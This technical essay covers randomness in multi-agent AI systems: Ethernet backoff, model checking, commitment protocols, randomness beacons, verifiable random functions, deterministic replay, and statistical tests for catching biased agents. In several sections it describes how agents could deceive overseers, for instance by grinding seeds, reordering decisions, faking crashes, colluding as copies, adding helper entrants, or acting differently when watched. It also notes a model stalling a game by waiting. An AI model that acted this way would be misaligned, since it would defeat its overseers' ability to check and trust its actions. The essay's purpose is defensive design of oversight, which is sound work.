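Engineers have used a specification of this kind for decades. On early Ethernet networks, many computers shared one cable, and two computers that transmitted at once garbled each other's data. The remedy was a random delay called binary exponential backoff. Chakraborty and Young (2020) consider Wi-Fi its most prominent use today.

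IEEE's *CSMA/CD backoff* (1997), an official interpretation of the Ethernet standard, quotes the rule. A station with a frame (a unit of data) to send does the following:

1. Wait until the cable is quiet, then transmit.
2. If there is a collision, send a short jamming signal so that every station involved notices, then stop.
3. After the nth collision, draw a whole number r from 0 to 2^k − 1, all equally likely, where k is n or 10, whichever is smaller.
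4. Wait r time slots and try again.
5. After 16 failed attempts, give up and report an error.

A slot is the time it takes to send 512 bits, or 51.2 microseconds at 10 megabits per second. O'Reilly's *Tabulation of Important Ethernet Parameters* lists the same limits of 10 doublings and 16 attempts for every speed from 1 to 1,000 megabits per second.

Suppose two stations have just collided. Each draws 0 or 1, so they collide again with probability 1/2. The next two ranges have four and eight values, so the probability of another collision falls to 1/4 and then 1/8. The probability that all 15 retries collide is 1/2^105, or about 1 in 4 × 10^31.

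This figure assumes independent draws, so the standard tells designers to minimize the correlation between the numbers that any two stations draw.

The range doubles because a station has no count of the others competing. If ten stations draw from two slots, exactly one of them takes the earlier slot only 1% of the time. If they draw from 1,024 slots, all ten choose different slots 96% of the time. Starting with a small range keeps delays short when only two stations compete.

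The cap and the attempt limit together bound the total random delay. The longest single wait is 1,023 slots, or 52 milliseconds. Over 15 retries, the random waits total at most 7,151 slots, or 0.37 seconds, not counting the time a station spends transmitting or waiting for a quiet cable. This limit holds whatever numbers the station draws, though delivery still depends on chance.

Each frame carries a 32-bit checksum, which receivers use to detect and discard garbled frames. The checksum can miss an error, but its reliability does not depend on the backoff times that stations draw.

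In the 1997 interpretation, IEEE ruled that a station may not wait less than the rule requires, for instance by always retransmitting immediately. A station may add delay, which slows only itself, but its average delay must not be shorter than the standard's. A station that always retransmitted immediately would never wait longer than a competitor that followed the rule, and two such stations would keep colliding until both gave up.

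The specification needs the random draw and the clause about correlation as well as the limit on the average wait, because two stations that always waited 1,000 slots would satisfy that limit and still collide every time.

The rule gets frames through but does not share the cable evenly. National Tsing Hua University's *CSMA/CD Collision Handling* notes that stations with few collisions tend to get ahead of those that have waited longer. Suppose two stations collide, one for the first time with a new frame and the other for the fifth time. The newcomer draws from two values and the other from 32. The newcomer goes first with probability 61/64 and the other with probability 1/64; otherwise they collide again. Like the philosophers' first algorithm, the rule does not guarantee that every participant gets to proceed.

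Outsiders can also test a product's behavior against a precise rule. The UNH InterOperability Laboratory's *Media Access Control (MAC) Test Suite* (2015) has separate tests for the attempt limit and the backoff rule, although the laboratory warns that its tests do not determine whether a product conforms to the standard.

### Checking a specification by machine

The calculations above cover a few simple cases. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, is a program that examines every possible run of a small system and computes the probabilities. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* describes how the program checked Lehmann and Rabin's algorithm.

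In the PRISM file, each philosopher has 12 possible states and follows 18 rules. Only one rule contains a random draw:

`[] p1=1 -> 0.5 : (p1'=2) + 0.5 : (p1'=3);`

If philosopher 1 is in state 1 (hungry and about to draw), the philosopher moves to state 2 (wait for the left fork) or state 3 (wait for the right fork), each with probability 0.5. This line specifies where the random choice happens, the options and their probabilities. The file creates the other philosophers by copying the first and renaming the variables, so all the philosophers are symmetric.

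The file leaves some choices open, such as when a philosopher gets hungry and who moves next. PRISM gives these choices no probabilities and considers every way a scheduler could make them. The main property it checks is:

`"hungry" => P>=1 [ true U "eat"]`

Whenever a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher, not necessarily the same one, eventually eats with probability one. This is true even if the scheduler is hostile, as long as it keeps activating everyone. Checks with the PRISM model checker found that this holds in every reachable state for tables of 3 to 10 philosophers, and for several larger tables of up to 30.

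PRISM can check a probability-one property by examining which states can lead to which others, without using the exact odds. Changing the line to 0.9 and 0.1 would not affect the answer. So a biased coin does not invalidate the proof that somebody eventually eats, as long as both sides remain possible and the draws remain independent, but it can make the wait much longer.

The odds matter once there is a time limit. PRISM can also compute the lowest probability, over all schedulers, that somebody eats within K steps, working backward from the end. With no steps left, the probability is 1 if somebody is eating and 0 otherwise. With k steps left, PRISM averages the results for k − 1 steps over the possible coin flips for each move open to the scheduler, then keeps the lowest average. For the two copies with fair coins, the probability of separating within k attempts is m(k) = 1/2 + m(k − 1)/2.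 Since m(0) = 0, this gives m(k) = 1 − 1/2^k, as before.

The time-bounded check for the philosophers needed a change to the algorithm. A scheduler that only has to activate everybody eventually can use up any fixed number of steps by repeatedly activating a philosopher who is waiting for a taken fork. The PRISM analysis therefore used a variant without the steps that change nothing. *Randomized Dining Philosophers Without Fairness Assumption*, by Duflot, Fribourg and Picaronny, presents this variant and proves that somebody eats with probability one even if the scheduler ignores some philosophers forever. However, under a malicious scheduler, the expected number of steps grows at least exponentially with the number of philosophers.

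This is consistent with Lynch and colleagues' bound of 63 time units, which assumes that every hungry philosopher moves at least once per unit. Duflot and colleagues instead count individual steps and let the scheduler neglect any philosopher. A time limit therefore means little unless the specification also describes the scheduler.

The main obstacle to such checks is the number of states. The original model has 956 states with three philosophers, 93,068 with five and 8.66 billion with ten, so each additional philosopher multiplies the number by almost ten. PRISM built the model for ten in about 7.5 seconds because the philosophers are so alike that it can store the states compactly, but few real systems are this regular.

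PRISM has also checked a version of Ethernet's backoff rule in which two stations start by colliding. Both eventually deliver their frames with probability one. The table gives the lowest probability that both finish by a deadline, over all the timings the model allows.

| Deadline (microseconds) | Range stops at 2 values | Range stops at 4 values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.583 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.870 | 0.838 |
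| 2,200 | 0.966 | 0.973 |
| 2,400 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| 3,000 | 0.9998 | 0.99996 |

The wider range makes tight deadlines harder to meet because the waits are longer, but it makes loose ones easier to meet because there are fewer repeated collisions. A designer can use such figures to choose the range. But the model has no attempt limit, and its range stops at two or four values instead of 1,024, so the results do not apply directly to the standard. Checking deadlines also takes a lot of computation. In one version of the model, tracking time up to 3,000 microseconds raised the number of states from 17,763 to more than 22 million.

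### What the scheduler may know

A specification must also state what the scheduler can find out, because even experts easily misjudge how coin flips and scheduling interact. Lehmann and Rabin admitted that they had written several incorrect proofs before the one they published. Saias (1995), in *Randomness versus Non-Determinism in Distributed Computing*, found the same kind of misjudgment in another algorithm that Rabin had published more than a decade earlier.

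Rabin's algorithm lets n processes take turns with a resource that only one can use at a time. They communicate through a single shared memory cell. Other researchers had proved that a deterministic algorithm needs a cell with at least n possible values to limit how often other processes can overtake a waiting process. With random draws, Rabin's algorithm needs far fewer values, and 5,000 are enough for about a million processes.

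In each round, the competing processes draw lottery tickets, and the highest ticket wins. A ticket is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a cap. The cell holds the highest ticket so far and a round number chosen at random from 100 possibilities. A process whose stored round number differs from the one in the cell draws a new ticket, so old tickets should rarely survive into a new round. Rabin claimed that if m processes take part in a round, each wins with probability at least about 2/(3m).

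The scheduler sees only whether each process is competing for the resource, using it, leaving it or doing something else, not which ticket the process holds. Saias showed that it can still work out the tickets. While the resource is free, the scheduler activates some process once, then activates many others twice each. If one of the others held the highest ticket, it would take the resource on its second step. If none of them takes it, the first process must hold the highest ticket. The scheduler then stops activating that process, which keeps its ticket. Over many rounds, the scheduler builds up a large reserve of processes with high tickets.

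The scheduler can then shut out a chosen victim. While the resource is busy, it lets the victim and many others draw tickets. When the resource becomes free, the scheduler activates the reserve first. About one in 100 reserve processes happens to have the current round number and so keeps its old ticket. If that ticket equals the highest one shown, the process takes the resource. With 1,000 reserve processes holding the right ticket, there is a 99.996% chance that at least one also has the right round number, so the victim almost never wins even though its draw was fair.

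Saias also found that Rabin's claim was badly worded, because the scheduler can influence how many processes take part. Suppose there are ten processes, and the scheduler activates process 1 while the resource is busy. When the resource becomes free, it activates process 2 twice, then process 3 twice, and so on until one of them wins. A round has exactly five participants only if process 5 wins, so process 1 loses every five-process round even though its tickets are fair.

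Rabin's bound holds if every participant draws a new ticket and the scheduler fixes the set of participants in advance. Eyal Kushilevitz and Rabin later repaired the algorithm so that processes reset their old values and each round's lottery takes place before the round begins.

For AI agents, the scheduler might be an orchestration program, a slow network or an attacker who can delay messages. It is safest to assume that its choices can depend on everything that has happened so far, as in PRISM's check of the philosophers. If a guarantee depends on keeping a draw secret, the specification should state who must not learn the result and for how long, and agents should discard old draws. The specification should also account for what an observer can infer from which agents succeed or fail.

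### Bounding the risk of a forbidden action

Some randomness in an agent's run does not come from a declared draw. For example, a tool that removes personal data from documents sometimes misses some, so a designer can't always guarantee that a file is safe to send. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute an upper bound on the probability that an action violates a policy. A monitor checks this bound before each action and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

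In their example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and emails the result to an outsider. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, sensitive data from file A remains after redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the email contains sensitive data from at least one file with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

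But the events may not be independent. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive, and never when file B is. The risk is then 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would allow the email under the independence assumption and block it under the worst case. The difference can be much larger. If a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate misses the same data each time, running it twice still leaves a 10% failure rate, while assuming independence would give 1%.

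An exact worst-case calculation must consider every combination of facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a faster method that tracks facts in pairs. They prove that it never underestimates the worst-case risk, though it may overestimate it.

They tested the method on sequences of agent actions from two benchmarks, using randomly generated failure rates. On one benchmark, a method that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the actions whose worst-case risk was above the limit, depending on the limit. The new method caught all such actions on both benchmarks, as the proof guarantees. Its rate of mistaken blocks is more informative, and was at most 1.7%. The method took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The researchers left out the more complex sequences because they could not compute the exact risk for comparison.

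The guarantee holds even if attackers know the policy and the tools' failure rates, but it assumes that they cannot bypass the monitor, change the policy or make the tools fail more often. The last assumption is strong, because an attacker who controls a document might phrase it so that the redaction tool misses something. The failure rates must also come from representative tests. Even if a tool makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3%.

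The worst-case bound is less useful for long runs because it can rise to 100%. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with about 63% if the files are independent. A monitor that uses the worst-case figure would block the merge even though it may be harmless.

This method accepts some risk of a violation, while the central rule for declared randomness accepts none. The difference is justified because nobody chose the redaction tool's failures, and banning all risk might stop the agent from sending anything. A designer who adds a coin flip chooses its possible results, so they can leave out the dangerous ones.

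### What the proofs leave out when the agent is a language model

Each philosopher in PRISM's model has 12 states and always follows its rules. A language-model agent's state includes all the text it has read and written, so a model checker cannot list every state.

It can instead check the software around the model, allowing for any decision the model might make, just as it does for the scheduler. For the two copies, it could confirm that no sequence of claims puts both on the payment page. This would hold however badly the models reasoned, as long as they could act only through the software.

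Liveness is harder to prove this way because an agent can choose to wait forever. Claude Opus 4.5 often stalled the dining philosophers game by waiting. A liveness proof therefore has to assume that the agents keep taking part, or the software has to replace any agent that waits too long.

A line such as "0.5 : login + 0.5 : payment" accurately describes a language model's behavior only if software makes the random choice and enforces it. If the line is just an instruction in the prompt, the model's copies may not choose each option half the time, and their choices may not be independent. Correlated choices can invalidate even a guarantee that something will happen with probability one.

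Finally, the options must be actions that the software can recognize. "Test the payment page" could cover anything from loading the page to placing an order with a customer's card. Solko-Breslin and colleagues face a similar problem, because their method requires specifying in advance how each tool handles data. They could model most simple commands by hand, but they point out that real agents often write and run their own scripts, whose effects nobody can model in advance.

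## The case for replayable agents and verifiable random draws

A specification gives the odds of a draw, but an overseer still has to check that the agent followed it. The strictest requirement is that every run be reproducible. An overseer could then *replay* a run by restarting the agent with its recorded inputs and seed and checking that its actions match the log.

The strongest argument for this demand is that replay lets developers test both faults and excuses. Suppose the two copies testing the web shop collide 15 times in a row. Fair coins do this in one run out of 32,768, but two generators with the same seed do it every time. With replay, a developer can stop the run at the first draw, inspect both generators, change a seed and see whether the collisions end. Without it, the developer has only a log of 15 collisions and must wait for the fault to return.

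Replay also makes it harder for an agent to blame chance. If a copy took the payment page and logged its coin flip as tails, an overseer can recompute the flip. If the result is heads, either the code is faulty or the log is false.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017), a law review article, explains how randomness that can't be checked weakens oversight. Any result that a draw could have produced looks valid, even one that should occur once in 100 draws. Someone who dislikes a result can also rerun the program, and a computer can produce thousands or millions of results in minutes. The article therefore calls for two guarantees. The rule and the inputs must reproduce the decision, and no interested party may control the random inputs. Replay can provide the first guarantee but not the second.

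### Making a language model repeat itself

At temperature zero, a language model's answers can still vary with server load. Thinking Machines showed that the main cause is batching. The server processes each user's request together with others, and those other requests affect the rounding. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers, but users control only their own. The common explanation had been that graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

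To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The fix was to rewrite the operations that sum many numbers so that they always add them in the same order. For example, the usual software might split a sum over 1,000 items into four parts of 250, and into a different number of parts when the load changes. The new version always uses parts of 256 items, with the remaining 232 in the last part. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The result is also the same whether the server processes a text all at once or token by token, so an auditor should be able to check a recorded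 answer in one pass without generating it again.

Even with this software, a model may give a different answer on a different GPU or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs can significantly change a model's responses. In reasoning models, a small rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of thought. A record for replay therefore has to include the hardware and software versions as well as the prompt.

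With deterministic inference, two copies with the same prompt always give the same answer at temperature zero, so teams of copies lose the accidental variation that sometimes led them to different answers.

### Recording the seed

An agent can randomize and still be replayable. Kroll and colleagues recommend computing all of a program's random values from one small recorded seed. The alternative, which they call unwieldy, is to record the program's entire environment. That might be necessary if, for example, the program based a random value on how long it had been running, which depends on what else the computer is doing.

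Recording the seed can make token sampling replayable too, because the same scores and random numbers produce the same tokens. Designers therefore don't have to turn sampling off, and turning it off can change how an agent behaves. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight small neural networks to swing up a jointed arm in a simulator. All eight scored −500, the minimum, when they always took their most probable action. The network with the best training record averaged −332 when it sampled its actions instead.

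The seed is only one of an agent's inputs. During a replay, the software also has to supply the recorded web pages, messages and clock readings instead of fetching new ones. A page may have changed since the run, and if the agent placed an order, the replay must not place it again.

Each copy in a replayable team needs its own seed. If a developer starts every copy with the same seed, such as 42, the copies are symmetric again and collide on every attempt. The launching program can compute the seeds from one master seed and each copy's number, so the overseer has to store only the master seed and the list of copies.

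A launching program that numbers the copies could also assign the pages directly, so random draws are worthwhile only if the assignment should be unpredictable or evenly shared. Copies without a common launcher can each take a seed from their own hardware and record it.

Kroll and colleagues warn that someone who knows the seed can also cheat by changing the order of decisions. Suppose an agent knows that its next two flips will be tails, then heads. It needs one flip to choose a page and another to decide whether it writes the report. If tails means the payment page, the agent can get that page by making that choice first. To prevent this, the software can compute each value from the seed and a label such as "run 14, page choice, attempt 3", so changing the order of decisions doesn't change the values.

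### What a perfect replay leaves open

An agent that chooses its own seed can cheat and still pass every replay. If it tries one seed after another, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find one that gives it the payment page ten times in a row. It can then record that seed truthfully, and a replay will reproduce all ten draws.

Liu's study separates the properties that people group under "auditability". Besides the arm, it used networks that balance a pole on a cart. The audit software kept its log as a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each fingerprint in the chain covers one record and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old record alters all the later fingerprints.

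The software also replayed the recorded actions in the simulator from the recorded seeds and compared the results. All of the nearly 2.9 million comparisons matched exactly. When Liu changed one number in the first record of a copied log, the checker rejected the copy at that record.

This tampering was easy to detect because Liu left the fingerprints unchanged. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them after changing it. To guard against this, the operator can regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party.

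Liu emphasizes that neither the hash chain nor the replay can establish that the software recorded events accurately. If the software writes a false entry, the chain preserves it. The replay in this study also took the actions as given, so it checked the simulator's responses but not how the networks chose their actions. It could not recover the state of the networks' random number generators.

A faithful record also doesn't show that an agent works well. The records of the arm-swinging networks passed every check even though the networks got the minimum score. Summaries of a record can mislead too. Liu extracted simple rules from the logs of two pole-balancing networks, and the rules agreed in all 77 situations that both sets covered. But in 10,000 new states, the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would produce with two actions. Liu tested small networks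 in simulators, but a language-model agent can also make bad decisions that its log records perfectly.

### Flipping a coin with an agent you don't trust

Two agents that don't trust each other can make a random choice together. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to flip a coin for the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then hear Alice report that he lost. The solution is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Suppose agents A and B come from different developers and both want the payment page. They can do the following:

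1. A chooses a long random number x and sends B its fingerprint, f(x).
2. B guesses whether x is even or odd.
3. A reveals x.
4. B computes f(x) and compares it with the fingerprint from step 1. If they match, B gets the payment page for a right guess, and A gets it for a wrong one.

A cannot switch to another number after hearing the guess, because the fingerprint would not match. B cannot work out x from its fingerprint if x is long. If A chose a number from 1 to 100, B could compute all 100 fingerprints and find the one that matches. If both agents finish, the result is fair as long as one of them made an honest random choice.

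The function f must also hide whether x is even, and a function that is hard to reverse can still fail to do this. Blum's full protocol avoids the problem by using squares. B publishes a number n, the product of two large primes, and A sends the remainder of x² after division by n.

As a small example, suppose n is 77 and A sends 4. Then x could be 2 or 9, because 9² is 81, which is 77 + 4. A calculation called the Jacobi symbol puts 2 and 9 in different classes. B guesses which class x is in, and knowing the 4 doesn't help. To cheat, A would have to know both 2 and 9, and their difference, 7, is a factor of 77. In general, an agent that could cheat could also factor n.

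Blum used 160-digit numbers, which are too small to be safe today. The protocol bars disputes more than five years after n is published, because by then somebody might have factored it. An overseer who stores such evidence for years should expect it to expire too.

Symmetric copies don't have different roles as Alice and Bob do, so both copies can commit to random numbers and then reveal them. They can agree that the copy with the higher number gets the payment page if the sum is even, and the other copy gets it if the sum is odd. If the numbers are equal, they draw again. One honest random number is enough to make this draw fair. If the higher number always won, a dishonest copy could gain an unfair advantage by committing to the highest number allowed.

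### The last to reveal can quit

In the four steps above, A knows the result after step 2, before B does. If A has lost, it can stop and pretend to have crashed. If the agents then start over, faking one crash raises A's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, and faking nine raises it to 99.9%.

Blum proposes that both sides sign their messages so that a judge can force them to finish. For AI agents, the orchestration software could be the judge and rule that an agent loses if it fails to reveal its number by a deadline. This removes the incentive to quit but also penalizes agents that really crash or whose messages arrive late.

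Without a judge, no number of extra rounds removes the advantage completely. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considers what each side would take as the result if the other side quit. Before the sides exchange any messages, these two fallback results are independent, but by the end they have to match. So at some point one side must learn something about the result before the other does, and it can quit if it dislikes what it learns.

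If honest agents always agree after r rounds, one side can shift the other's result by at least 1/(8r + 2) in probability, which is 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds. Cleve also describes a protocol that reduces the advantage. The two sides flip r coins one after another and go with the majority. If the side that can see each coin first quits, the other side flips the remaining coins alone. Quitting then shifts the result by at most an amount proportional to 1/√r. With 101 coins, quitting at the first unfavorable coin shifts the result by about 4 percentage points, compared with the minimum of 0.12 points.

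These protocols keep one agent from cheating the other, but the two can still collude to deceive an overseer. If A and B are copies of one model and both want A to have the payment page, A can tell B in advance which guess will be wrong. The overseer can prevent this by contributing a random number too. As Kroll and colleagues point out, a suitable protocol gives an unpredictable result as long as at least one participant's number is random.

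### Public beacons

With a randomness beacon, the agents don't have to exchange numbers, and neither can spoil the draw by quitting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has operated a prototype since 2013, according to its *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes the current version, which publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value has a number, a time stamp and a signature. Each also includes the hash of the previous value, so even NIST cannot secretly change an old one.

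Two numbered copies of an agent could agree that the last bit of the random value published at noon decides which of them tests the payment page. Anyone can check the assignment later. The copies have to name the value in advance, because an agent that could choose afterward from the 60 values published in an hour would almost certainly find one that gave the result it wanted.

The operator of a beacon might know or choose a value before publishing it. Kroll and colleagues report some distrust of NIST's beacon because in 2007 NIST standardized a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely created a backdoor. They suggest mixing numbers from several sources. But the operator of a beacon that publishes after another could see the earlier value and choose its own to produce a particular mixture. Under NIST's draft reference, each beacon value therefore includes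 a commitment to the randomness in the next one.

### Proving one draw at a time

Beacon values are unsuitable for a draw that must stay secret, such as which of four servers a security patrol will inspect next, because an attacker could read the value as soon as the patrol does.

The patrol could instead compute its choices from a secret seed, but then it could lie about the results and nobody could check. If it published the seed, anyone could check its past choices but also predict its future ones. *Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) solves this problem with a function whose owner can prove that one value is correct without revealing the others.

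The owner keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each input, such as "inspection 212", the owner uses the secret key to compute a value and a proof, and anyone can use the proof and the public key to check the value. Only one value for each input has a valid proof, even if the owner chose the public key dishonestly. Earlier values and proofs do not help anyone predict the next value.

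Micali and colleagues build their function from roots, which are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the public key contains the numbers 77 and 2, and inspection 212 has the exponent 7. The owner must find a number below 77 whose seventh power leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 77. The only such number is 30. Anyone can check this by multiplication, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to find the root without the secret factors. Each inspection has a different exponent, and further steps turn the roots into random-looking bits.

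The patrol can inspect the server that the function selects, then publish the value and proof. But the owner of the secret key can compute its future values, and if it knows the inputs, it can try many keys before choosing which public key to publish. To prevent this, the owner can publish the public key early and include a later beacon value in each input. Nobody can then compute the draw before the beacon publishes its value, and only the owner can compute it until the proof is published. The owner can still refuse to publish a proof, so the rules must treat a missing proof as a violation.

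### A lottery that outsiders could check

Kroll and colleagues apply several of these methods to the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. A program puts the applicants from each region in random order, and the government selects people from the top of each list. The program gets its random numbers from the operating system in a way that apparently makes the draw impossible to repeat, and reading or testing the code can't fix this. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the government to announce incorrect results.

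Some applicants suspect favoritism. Winners may face reprisals from people who see a visa as evidence of secret collaboration with the United States, so they may need to prove that the draw was random.

Publishing all the data would violate applicants' privacy. Replacing their names with numbers would let officials assign the winning numbers to their favorites after the draw. Kroll and colleagues propose that the State Department publish a commitment to its software long before the draw, and another commitment to the applications. The seed for the draw would combine a number the department had published in advance, a number from a public ceremony or independent organizations, and data that identify each application.

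The department would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software and data produce the announced result. The proof would not reveal the software or the data, but a court could later demand the originals and check them against the commitments.

This is a proposal, not a working system, and it does not fully solve the problem of fictitious entries. Officials could add invented applicants and give any visas they won to people of their choice. AI agents could similarly launch helpers and enter them in a draw. If nine agents enter once each and a tenth enters ten times, the tenth's chance of winning is 53% instead of 10%. Every replay would still show that the draw was fair, so the overseer also has to control who can enter.

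### What replay costs

Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines' test, one GPU running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the standard software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. Thinking Machines had put little effort into making the deterministic software faster.

If ordinary software makes the random draws, an overseer can check them by recomputing each one from the seed and the labels, without running the language model. A developer can also test the surrounding software by recording the model's answers and replaying them. Deterministic inference is necessary only to check that the model would have given the recorded answers.

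Seeds and fingerprints take a few dozen bytes each, but an agent's other inputs can be large. Liu's log for the pole-balancing task took 61.3 megabytes, or 12.3 after standard compression, although each state in that task is only four numbers. A language-model agent's record has to include every web page, file and message it read. Some of these may contain customers' data, so the record needs protection.

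A seed also makes draws predictable to anyone who learns it. An attacker who knows the security patrol's seed can always choose a server that the patrol will not inspect. A weak seed can be just as bad, because an attacker can guess it. If the software takes its seed from the time of day in milliseconds, there are only 86.4 million possibilities. An attacker who has watched 15 inspections can try them all and will usually find only one that matches what the patrol did.

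Seeds should therefore be long and random, and they should stay secret until the run is over. The launching software should also hide them from the agents, because an agent that knows in advance that it will draw the payment page can prepare to misuse it.

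## Telling intended randomness from misbehavior

An overseer needs the seed or a proof to check a random draw by replay. Often the overseer has only a record of what the agent did, for instance when another company runs the agent or when the variation comes from token sampling.

One accurate log entry is enough to rule out intended randomness if the action was never a permitted option, as when a copy in the web-shop example edits the payment page. The entry doesn't show whether the cause was a software fault, a misread instruction or a deliberate choice.

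A copy that claims the payment page too often is much harder to catch. The rules permit each claim, so the overseer has to judge from the frequency.

### How many draws it takes

A fair coin rarely lands tails exactly half the time, so the overseer has to decide how large a deviation to tolerate. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of flagging a fair coin and to require an 80% chance of flagging a biased one. If the biased coin lands tails with probability p, the number of draws needed is approximately

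n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The required number of draws is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so a bias one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many draws to detect.

| Probability of tails | Draws needed | Time at one draw a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 days |
| 0.6 | about 190 | 6 months |
| 0.55 | about 780 | 2 years |
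| 0.51 | about 19,600 | 54 years |

The first row doesn't use the formula. Six flips of a fair coin all match only 3% of the time, so six flips are enough to flag a coin that always lands tails.

Rare actions also take many runs to observe. If an agent takes an action once in 1,000 runs on average, an overseer has to watch about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. If the overseer reads only a random 1% of runs, the agent has to complete about 300,000 runs to give the same chance, and by then it will have taken the action about 300 times. If software can recognize the action, it can check every run and catch the first instance. These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way in watched and unwatched runs.

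### Making a violation visible in one draw

Engineers faced this problem with Wi-Fi, where a station can take more than its share of the channel by choosing short waiting times and passing them off as random. *CWmin Estimation and Collision Identification in Wi-Fi Systems* (2021) reviews earlier ways of catching such stations. In one, the access point records each station's waits and flags any station whose average wait is shorter than that of a station following the standard.

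This quickly detects stations that shorten their waits a lot. If the rule is to draw a wait of 0 to 15 slots and a station draws from 0 to 7, its average wait is 3.5 slots instead of 7.5, and about eight draws are enough to detect the difference with the error rates used above. A station that shortens its waits only slightly can go unnoticed for much longer.

*Security and Privacy Issues in Wireless Mesh Networks* (2013) describes a different remedy that Kyasanur and Vaidya proposed. The receiver chooses the random wait and sends it to the station. Because the receiver knows the correct wait, it doesn't need to collect an average to catch a station that transmits early. However, everyone has to trust the receiver, which could give its rivals long waits.

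*Performance Analysis of Contention Window Cheating Misbehaviors in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (2010) describes a compromise by Guang and Assi in which the station still draws its own wait, but from a range whose lower limit the receiver can compute. Any wait below that limit is direct evidence of a violation. Designers of AI agents can do something similar by having the launching software make the draw, so that a single wrong action exposes an agent that ignores the result.

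### Draws with many options

Many draws have more than two options, such as choosing which of 10,000 servers to inspect. The usual measure of error is the total variation distance, ε, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and declared probabilities. For a coin that lands tails 55% of the time instead of 50%, ε is 0.05.

*Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of draws needed to tell a distribution that matches the declared one from a distribution at least ε away. For n options and a fixed error rate, this number is on the order of √n/ε². Testing a patrol that chooses among 10,000 servers therefore takes about 50 times as many inspections as testing one that chooses among four, although there are 2,500 times as many servers.

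The overseer can sometimes detect a problem before seeing most of the options. An early test by Goldreich and Ron counts repeated choices. Four hundred inspections form 79,800 pairs. If the patrol chooses evenly among 10,000 servers, about eight of those pairs will be of the same server. If it secretly ignores half the servers, about 16 will be.

These tests check whether the agent follows the declared probabilities exactly, which even an honest agent may not do. Gu and colleagues found that language models usually fail when they try to choose at random, and with enough draws an exact test will flag even a harmless bias of 0.1%. The overseer can instead accept any probabilities close enough to the declared ones. With two options, this doesn't require many more draws. Accepting any coin with a probability of heads between 0.49 and 0.51, while still catching one at 0.55, takes nearly 1,000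 draws instead of 780.

With many options, tolerating deviations from the declared probabilities can require many more draws. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) show in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that, for n options, the number of draws rises from the order of √n to the order of n/log n if the overseer accepts deviations up to half the size of those the test must catch. For 10,000 options, these expressions are 100 and about 1,100, before constant factors. This is another reason to let software make the draw, because an honest agent's choices will then match the declared probabilities closely enough for an exact test.

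### False alarms among many agents

A test with a 5% false alarm rate may be reasonable for one agent, but an overseer who applies it every week to 1,000 honest agents will get about 50 false alarms a week.

False alarms can easily outnumber correct flags. Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents have coins that land tails 55% of the time, and every agent makes 780 draws a week. The test flags about eight of the ten and about 50 honest agents, so roughly six out of seven flagged agents are honest.

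Striking patterns also turn up by chance. An honest agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of drawing the payment page ten times in a row, but among 1,000 honest agents that make ten draws each, there is a 62% chance that at least one does. An overseer who notices such a streak should therefore test the agent on new draws instead of counting the streak as evidence.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 agents, each test gets a rate of 0.005%, and the chance of any false alarm in a given week is at most 5%. An overseer then needs about 2,400 draws per agent, three times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of catching a coin biased to 0.55.

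For draws with many options, a stricter test can require a smaller increase in the number of draws. Repeating any test and taking the majority result makes it stricter, but multiplies the number of draws by the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted error rate. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that when there are enough options, the best test multiplies the number by only the square root of that logarithm. Reducing δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000 then takes about 1.8 times as many draws, compared with 3.3 times for repetition.

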